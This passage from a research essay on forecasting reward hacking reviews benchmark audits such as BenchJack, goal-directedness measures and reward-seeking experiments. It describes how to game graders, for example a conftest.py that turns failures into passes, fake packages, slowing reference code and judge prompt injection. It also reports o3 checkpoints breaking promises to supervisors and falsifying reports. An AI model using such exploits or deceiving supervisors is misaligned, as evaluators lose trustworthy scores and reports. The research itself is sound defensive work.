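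In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to find such flaws before agents do. They reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation between agent and grader | SWE-bench Verified runs the tests alongside the agent's own files |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
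| Grader executes the agent's text as code | AgentBench runs some submitted answers as Python |
| Judging model open to instructions | WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it |
| Weak text matching | One long answer listing the numbers from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" satisfies many WebArena tasks |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench does not treat a crash in its scoring function as a failure |
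| Trust in output the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives a container control over the machine that hosts it |

They turned these classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers, and then into BenchJack, an auditor that uses a coding agent to do the checking. In the first of three stages, reconnaissance, the auditor finds the scoring functions, the task files and every point where agent-controlled data reaches the grader. It then scans for each class of flaw and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit.

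To stay relevant to ordinary agents, the exploit must run the benchmark through its official entry point, leave the benchmark's code unchanged until the evaluation starts, and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Without these rules, anyone could get a perfect score by rewriting the grader beforehand.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and other work, and it reported 219 distinct flaws. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that the exploit worked only on the database portion.

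Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is. A hundred errors in individual tasks may matter less than one shared container. Poor isolation and misplaced trust in the agent's output were the most common causes of successful exploits.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, it often found new ones. One round cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena within three rounds. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly hackable after their single repair. Wang and colleagues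 attribute this to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a patch to the code cannot fix.

Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though some may still exist. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such repairs change what ordinary models do.

### Audits of terminal and code-training tasks

Other audits in 2026 examined tasks individually. Like BenchJack, they count a task as hackable if an attacker can pass it without doing it, a more practical definition than Skalse and colleagues' formal one.

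In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks in which agents work through a computer's command line. They told three models to pass each task without solving it, and hid the grader's code from them. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing fake packages, running a dummy process with the right name, and replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected text.

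The attackers passed 4,848 times. A judging model classed 75 percent of these runs as hacks, and the researchers checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack by hand and found no false positives. They counted 323 hackable tasks, or 16 percent. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22 percent. Both papers report the same 3,632 hacks by the same three models, as does *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which counts 331 environments. The whole increase between June and October came from the Terminal-Bench family of tasks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. This suggests the researchers changed how they grouped overlapping tasks rather than finding new exploits. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47.

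Even 47 is far below BenchJack's result of nearly all 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench, probably because BenchJack read the grader's code and used a flaw that all the tasks shared. Bercovich and colleagues' exploits are specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to patch.

An exploit that Zhong and colleagues found in KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, shows how much reading the grader can add. KernelBench calculates the speed-up as

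speed-up = running time of the reference code ÷ running time of the agent's code.

Anyone looking at this formula can see that the result rises if the agent's code gets faster or the reference code gets slower. An attacker with access to the grader's code made the reference do useless work before each timed run and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers without that access never found the trick in 49 attempts on the same task, although they could in principle have worked it out.

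For code-training tasks, the main difficulty is telling an exploit from a correct answer. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on the same inputs. A patch counted as an exploit only if the two behaved differently on some input. One exploit checked which test was running and changed its behaviour only for two specific test names.

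With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks seemed hackable, but on three of them the only passing patches were the reference fix, which left 11 (22 percent). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the hackable share averaged 58 percent over three runs. Both attackers could see the tests and the start of the reference fix. When Rajan withheld the fix from Sonnet 5.5, the share fell to 32 percent, and 31 percent of its supposed exploits turned out to be the reference fix, perhaps because doing the task is the shortest way to pass when the repair is small.

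| Audit | What the attacker could see | Hackable tasks | How the researchers confirmed an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack, ten benchmarks | The grader's code | Nearly all, on nine benchmarks | Ran it through the official entry point |
| Terminal tasks, June | The task | 323 of 1,968 (16%) | A judging model, and a manual check of 49 environments |
| Terminal tasks, October | The task | 409 of 1,860 (22%) | The same |
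| Code repairs, Sonnet 4 | The task, tests and part of the reference fix | 11 of 49 (22%) | Compared its behaviour with the reference fix |
| Code repairs, Sonnet 5.5 | The same | 28 or 29 of 49 (58%) | The same |

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may still be correct, since a fault can have several valid repairs. Counting only differences on inputs that the fault report mentions lowers Rajan's figures to 8 percent for Sonnet 4 and 22 percent for Sonnet 5.5. Each of these percentages depends on both the tests and the attacker, so "58 percent of tasks are hackable" means little without knowing which attacker was used and what it could see.

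Rajan also examined 873 attempts from data that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent. The researchers had kept each attempt because its code passed the tests, but 19 percent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. A reviewing model judged 6.9 percent of the attempts to be wrong fixes, though different reviewers would put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 percent. One of these wrong fixes handled the exact input in the test as a special case. Flaws of the kind that audits look for had therefore already let wrong code into training.

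### Possible exploits and actual ones

An audit shows which exploits a configuration permits, but a given model may never use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 terminal tasks, and recorded every time an agent opened those files. Every agent had the same exploit available, so an audit of the tasks alone would have given the same result for all agents.

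| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% |

When the instructions named the folder and told agents not to read it, GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but Gemini still did on 16.3 percent of tasks. Instructions are part of the configuration, so a careful forecaster would have included the warning. But its wording doesn't explain why it made one model open the folder less and another open it more. Those differences presumably come from how the developers trained the models. None of these audits included a forecast based on a model's training, which would require a different exercise from auditing a task.

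A single hacking rate for each model wouldn't solve the problem. Roth and colleagues also tested four models on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions much as the faulty median test does. Each model exploited between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks, but at most 2 percent of those on another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked more often than the other three on the tasks with the added folder, but less often on ImpossibleBench.

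Ordinary use can produce far fewer exploits than an audit would suggest. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, describes a check of 4,352 runs that confirmed only four hacks. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, and the developers attribute them mainly to defects in the task and its grading. Their location fits a configuration description well, but it would also fit an agent that wanted high scores and rarely had a chance to exploit a task, so it doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

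Audits can also miss flaws. Rajan's attackers found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and Rajan wrote a new test to block each one. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models on the tasks where the attackers had found nothing, and judging models confirmed that 12 (0.9 percent) were wrong. Some of these may have been honest mistakes rather than exploits. The distinction matters for forecasting what a model will try next, but not for forecasting where wrong answers will earn full marks.

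### Does the auditor borrow a goal?

BenchJack instructs its auditor to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The terminal audits gave their attackers similar instructions, and Everitt and colleagues define incentives by what optimal policies do. A critic could say that this approach still uses the intentional stance, because the forecaster claims not to ascribe a goal to the model but relies on a search by another model that has been given that goal.

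The natural reply is that the goal is only a way to search for flaws. A company that hires someone to test its office security can learn which doors are weak without concluding that its staff would break in. If this is right, the results should still hold once the goal is removed, and a search without the goal should also be able to find flaws.

The results do hold up. The conftest.py file turns failures into passes whoever adds it and for whatever reason, and researchers confirm this by running it. Some searches also manage without the goal:

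- BenchJack's checklist includes running an agent that gives only empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring has a flaw.
- Simple pattern-matching software can find places where a grader runs submitted text as code.
- Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, spoiled them in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The attacking models had not exploited any of these five.

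*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) goes further by using proof. One agent translates the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and a separate agent, running on the same model, translates the tests. The proof-checking language Lean then checks whether the two translations contradict each other. For the median function, the description implies f(1, 2, 3, 4) = 2.5, but the tenth test requires f(1, 2, 3, 4) = 3. No function can satisfy both, so it follows, without assuming that the agent wants to pass, that it can pass all the tests only by departing from the description or interfering with the tests.

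Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1 percent of tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 percent, compared with 39.8 percent when they just asked a model to judge. However, it raised more false alarms on sound tasks (6.0 percent compared with 2.3 percent). Its proofs also cover only the translations, which may be unfaithful to the originals. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 proofs by hand, they found 52 faithful.

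So forecasters can in principle do without ascribing a goal, but this has a practical drawback. Wang and colleagues say that fixed rules are poor at catching errors of logic, and it is hard to see how spoiling correct outputs at random would have led to the idea of slowing down KernelBench's reference code. But ascribing a goal biases the search towards flaws that a clever attacker would use. In another set of training data, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only changes unrelated to the reported fault, so a patch that ignored the fault got full reward. A model could earn that reward by accident, without aiming for a high score.

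The reply works less well when the forecaster moves from claiming that an exploit exists to predicting that a given model will use it, because the prediction needs another premise. In training, that premise can be that selection makes high-scoring attempts more common, whatever the model wants. The forecaster still has to estimate how often attempts will find the exploit, but doesn't need to ascribe a goal to the model.

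No such selection takes place when a finished model is in use. Wang and colleagues rely instead on the generalisation that agents converge on the easiest path to a high score, whether or not it involves doing the task. If that were reliable, the auditor's goal would be a good proxy for the model's. But in Roth and colleagues' tests, the solution was in a folder, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it alone on about two thirds of the tasks when given no warning.

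In the median function example, the special case and the edited test file both score 10, and the diagram again gives no reason to expect one over the other. To predict which the agent will choose, a forecaster needs either a record of what similar agents have done or a claim about what this one wants.

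## A calculation that compares the two descriptions

A forecaster with a record of an agent's past behaviour can expect the agent to do in each situation what it did there before, or can find a goal that fits the record and expect the agent to pursue it in other situations. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to compare the two approaches numerically. It calls a system a "device" if a table from inputs to outputs describes it better than a statement of what it optimises, and an "agent" if the statement describes it better.

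Any system can be described in both ways. One of their examples is AlphaGo's network for proposing moves, which can play Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

A device table lists how the system responds to each input but, unlike a configuration description, leaves out how the grader scores the responses.

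### The two mixtures

An observer doesn't know beforehand which table or which goal to try, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates. Let x be the inputs a system received and y the actions it took. The device mixture is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x),

where d(y | x) is the probability that device d would have taken those actions, and w_d is the weight the observer gives to that device in advance. The agent mixture is the same kind of sum over goals:

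M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).

Here π_u is the policy of an agent with goal u. It takes the best action for that goal with probability 1 − ε and a different one with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε either, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. A system can therefore pursue its goal clumsily and still count as an agent.

If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

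P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Both mixtures are penalised for flexibility. A set of tables that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability across many behaviours, so it assigns little to the one that occurred.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture had four goals, one for each balloon. The device tables took two inputs, the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different tables.

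The results below are negative logarithms of the probability that each mixture gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
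| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means that the moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

Two of these results show how much the outcome depends on which candidates are compared. For the triangle that changed balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent mixture that lets the goal change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent's figure was 92.14, and the device would have won easily. For the wall-following triangle, the four candidate goals did not include avoiding walls, though someone might say that this is what the triangle "wants".

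A high posterior means only that one description did better than the other. The calculation gives a 92 percent probability that the random triangle is a device, but assigning probability 1/4 to each move would score 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

### Six episodes of a coding agent

The same formulas apply to an agent that repairs the median function. Suppose it can take four actions: write an honest fix, fit its answer to the tests, alter the tests, or report failure. It works in three types of environment, and exactly one action scores in each.

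| Environment | Action that scores | Best action for the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests, some of them hidden, in a locked file | Honest fix | Honest fix |
| A faulty test in a locked file | Fitting the answer to the tests | Honest fix |
| A faulty test in an open file, with special cases blocked | Altering the tests | Honest fix |

The forecaster watches six episodes, two of each type, and the agent takes the scoring action every time. The forecaster considers two candidate goals, scoring and doing the intended task, and gives each a weight of one half.

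For simplicity, let the device's only input be the type of environment. If A is the number of actions, T_c the number of episodes of type c, and T_{c,i} the number of those in which the agent took action i, then

M_d = the product, over types c, of (A − 1)! · (T_{c,1}! · … · T_{c,A}!) / (T_c + A − 1)!.

Each type contributes 3! × 2! / 5! = 0.1, which is the probability of the first action (1/4) times the probability of repeating it (2/5). The three types together give M_d = 0.1³ = 0.001.

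For an agent with one best action per episode, let T be the number of episodes and K the number in which it took that action. Then

π_u = (1 / (A − 1))^(T − K) × 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, K)),

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K episodes out of T. The goal of scoring matches all six episodes, so it gets 1/7, or about 0.1429. The intended task matches only the two with sound tests, so it gets (1/3)⁴ × 1/(7 × 15), or about 0.0001. Averaging the two goals gives M_g ≈ 0.0715, and

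P(agent) ≈ 0.0715 / (0.0715 + 0.001) ≈ 0.986.

The device description does worse because it requires learning the right action separately for each type of environment. The agent description requires learning only how reliably the system takes the best action, and all six episodes provide evidence about that. The record also favours the goal of scoring over the goal of doing the intended task by 1,215 to 1.

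Now suppose that all six episodes had sound tests, and the agent wrote an honest fix each time. The device mixture gives this record a probability of 1/84, and each goal gives it 1/7. The agent description is still more probable, at about 0.92, but the two goals are equally likely. If the next environment has a faulty test in a locked file, the agent mixture gives about 46 percent to an honest fix and the same to fitting the answer to the tests. The forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the system is better described as an agent without being able to tell whether it will cheat.

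### A fourth environment

Suppose that after the original six episodes, the agent encounters a fourth type of environment, where a bug in the grader gives a point only for reporting failure. The agent has never reported failure before.

The device table has no entry for this environment, so it gives each action a probability of 1/4. If an agent's goal is to score and it has taken the scoring action six times out of six, it takes that action again with probability (6 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 7/8. Weighting the two mixtures by their posterior probabilities gives a probability of about 0.87 for reporting failure.

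So the agent description transfers to an environment where the device table is useless. But the goal alone predicts only that the agent will probably take whichever action scores. The forecaster has to read the new grader to find out that this action is reporting failure. A forecaster who knew the goal but hadn't read the grader, and thought each action equally likely to be the one that scores, would be back at 1/4.

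The figure of 7/8 also assumes that the agent knows which action scores. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this assumption can matter even for a competent agent with a known goal. In its example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments on patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and must then treat patients whose blood pressure is kept fixed by another drug. Two models of how the illness works fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment gives a good outcome for 20 percent of the new patients and the second for 80 percent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

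Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour sometimes rules out particular actions in a new environment, and they give the exact conditions for this. In the medical example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment. For the coding agent, a forecaster would need to know whether the agent can see the bug, for instance by reading the grader's code or the results of earlier attempts.

### Richer devices, longer lists of goals

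The figure of 0.986 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from comparing the agent with a very crude device, one that treats each environment as unrelated to the others. The definition of a device does not require this. Suppose the forecaster adds another device, which reads the configuration and takes the scoring action with some unknown reliability. This device gives the six episodes a probability of 1/7, just as the goal of scoring does, and it also transfers to the fourth environment.

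| Change to the calculation | P(agent) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.986 |
| The new rule gets a tenth of the device weight | 0.82 |
| The new rule gets half of the device weight | 0.50 |
| The prior probability of an agent is 1 in 100 | 0.42 |
| Every way of assigning a best action to the three types counts as a goal | 0.72 |

The new rule closely resembles the generalisation behind many configuration descriptions, that agents converge on the easiest path to a high score. A forecaster could treat it as a fact about models trained in a certain way, without ascribing any desire to them. The six episodes are therefore good evidence against a table with separate entries, but they give no reason to prefer ascribing a goal over using a rule that mentions the score.

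Orseau and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this. If the devices include every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, some of them are interpreters that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of such an interpreter to the description, however long the record becomes. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens the effect, and note that an observer's prior could also reflect background knowledge and limited computing power.

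The last line of the table concerns the goals. With four actions and three types of environment, there are 64 ways to assign a best action to each type. If all 64 count as goals, the posterior falls to 0.72. More importantly, the transfer disappears, because any action might then be best in the fourth environment and the agent mixture also gives each one a probability of 1/4. The agent description did well because the forecaster had named two plausible goals in advance.

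McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a more general result. For any deterministic behaviour, there is some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment for which that behaviour is uniquely optimal. Their construction ascribes to the system the belief that if it ever acts differently, it will lose all hope of success. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for anyone who hopes to detect agents from their behaviour, which is the aim of the 2018 calculation. They acknowledge that such ascriptions are rarely useful and that their framework provides no way to judge which ascriptions are better. Orseau and colleagues' weights provide a way, but the observer has to choose them.

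*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two further criticisms. The first is that the comparison can't distinguish a device from an agent in very simple settings. The formulas above confirm this, since with two actions and one type of environment, a device and an agent whose goal fits perfectly both get 1/(T + 1), however many episodes the forecaster watches. The second is that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal. For example, a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, though it has no goal.

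### Measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, without a rival description as the benchmark. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision, their measure is

G = the maximum, over β, of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/A)],

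where A is again the number of actions, and π_β is a policy that favours actions with higher utility more strongly as β grows. They give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes towards the cheese, it gets ln 2, or about 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, it gets 0.19.

For the coding agent's six episodes, the goal of scoring gets ln 4, or about 1.39, while the intended task gets 0.02. If all the episodes had sound tests, both goals would get 1.39, so this measure couldn't distinguish them either.

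MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. With enough candidate goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would be uninformative. If the researcher leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different situations.

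A system can also do badly at a task because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate this from lack of effort:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

Everitt and colleagues estimated full ability by testing models on the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using an instrument that gave noisy measurements of their heights. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which the researchers take as a sign that goal-directedness is partly intrinsic to a model. But all four tasks involved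 stacking blocks, and the measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would miss a model that worked hard for a score its user hadn't asked it to pursue.

### The eye-of-the-beholder objection

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, mainly because the same goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. It may want to eat now or to keep the cheese for later. Each description can fit what the mouse has done so far, so a researcher has to choose one before measuring anything.

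MacDermott and colleagues also describe cases where their measure gives odd results. If there is no cheese on the grid, every route is equally good for getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. The measure is zero here, which seems reasonable if it is meant to measure evidence, because nothing the mouse does could provide any. Adding a second mouse causes a more serious problem, because if both are after the same piece, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

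Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) had trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to detect whether its training had scored all the tokens in each text or only a few, as a stand-in for goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because raw weights are much harder to interpret than activations. But Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse that gets cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow.

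They conclude that these measures reveal how well a formal model fits a system, and do not reveal a property of the system itself.

The best reply accepts that the measures are relative but denies that this makes them arbitrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame. Once a forecaster has fixed the actions, the goals and their weights, anyone can repeat the calculation and get 0.986. The resulting forecast, a 7/8 probability that the agent will report failure in the fourth environment, can also turn out to be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are "amenable" to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided researchers state their assumptions and use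 the measures only in suitable settings.

A forecaster still has to decide how finely to describe the agent's goal, but needs to settle only the distinctions that affect the next case. Whether the coding agent wants points or the grader's approval makes no difference in the first three environments, but it would matter if a grader awarded points for work it openly disapproved of.

Evidence from inside a model can also show that it was pursuing a goal it failed to reach. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid, and trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these would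 be right by chance, since there are only four directions. Editing the activations in a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the reconstructed picture to choose them.

Arghal and colleagues also found an example of the beholder's difficulty. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. A forecaster who described the goal only as "reach the goal square" would not have predicted this. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

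Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent provides a more direct test of whether a goal helps explain a system's behaviour. They define a system as an agent if it would behave differently once its actions had different consequences. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, but the rock will stay the same size if the pipe gets wider. By this definition, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, because it no longer adapts, although the training process is an agent. A language model may be different, since its instructions can describe a change. To test the coding agent, one would change which action scores, make sure the agent knows, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

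## Experiments that change the model's beliefs or its environment

Researchers who write about what AI models want have often skipped tests of that kind. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals nobody intended, for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, and describing models in mentalistic language that the results don't support. These critics, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

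They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The phrase became famous as her own invention, although nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing. Terrace also suggested that Nim signed more or less at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

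Some well-known stories about AI have similar weaknesses. GPT-4 supposedly set out to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and then lied to the worker. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf. A study of models cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might just have played badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74 percent of its games.)

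They also suspect that many experiments are persuasive because their scenarios are menacing. If a researcher tells a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, and the model wavers, it seems to be resisting shutdown. A researcher could set up the same conflict harmlessly by telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavered just as often over desserts, its wavering over shutdown would be poor evidence that it wants to survive.

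None of this rules out ascribing goals to models. Summerfield and colleagues mention the intentional stance as a habit that misleads people, but Dennett proposed it as a way to make predictions, which researchers can check.

### One change at a time

Researchers could give two copies of the median agent the same task and the same ten tests, and vary only what each copy believes about its grader. One copy would believe that the grader rewards any code that passes, and the other that the grader penalizes special cases. Of the four goals considered earlier for this agent, only a wish to please the grader would make the two copies behave differently.

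Researchers could also correct the tenth test without changing the agent, or give the faulty task to agents built on different models. By 2026, they had run experiments of all three kinds.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on beliefs. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They measured reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. A reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers made models believe that the grader wanted one thing and someone else wanted the opposite.

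The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one such trial, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Someone who saw only the final answer would have concluded that the model cared more about users than about graders.

Instead, the researchers trained each model on synthetic documents, which are invented news articles, memos, textbooks and the like, all written as if some fact were true. For most of the experiments, the facts concerned three choices of Python style that have no right answer:

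- whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop;
- whether to use single or double quotation marks;
- whether to catch errors or let the program fail.

One document is the transcript of an imaginary OpenAI meeting where a speaker presents double quotation marks as a matter of company values. There were about 4,600 documents for each side of a disagreement.

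The documents describe what graders or people prefer and never what AI models do, since a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about. This precaution was sensible because Hu, Wright and colleagues found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that documents discussing Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower how often the model reward hacked.

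An early version of the experiment used documents about only one party's preference. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started using comprehensions.

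In the final version, two parties always disagree. Let G be the grader, D the developer's leadership and f a feature such as comprehensions. One copy of the model learns that G prefers f and D prefers the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that contain f, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f).

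A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Both copies read about the same feature and the same two parties, so a reminder of them should not by itself produce a gap. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

### A check on models with known targets

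To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for one of these parties in workspaces where all three wanted different things, and kept the runs in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the result.

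On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified whom each of the three versions was trained to please. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 percentage points. On three other kinds of coding task, the measure still worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

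The researchers attribute the failure to the version of the model trained to please users, not to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the version for users had learned its role less well than the others. Such explanations are easy to find after a failure. It is more reassuring that training the model to please users moved its gaps towards users, compared with the original.

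### Broken promises

The researchers then studied four checkpoints of o3, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run intended to improve capabilities, with no safety training, so their behaviour may differ from that of the publicly released o3.

The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader disagreed with. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and EU law, the tendency to side with one over the other stayed flat or changed much less. If the later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, that tendency should have grown too. The rise was clear on the short Python problems but weaker on longer programming exercises, and the researchers don't know why.

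They also tested honesty, because using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. Some copies of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

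| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A second task, which tempts the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

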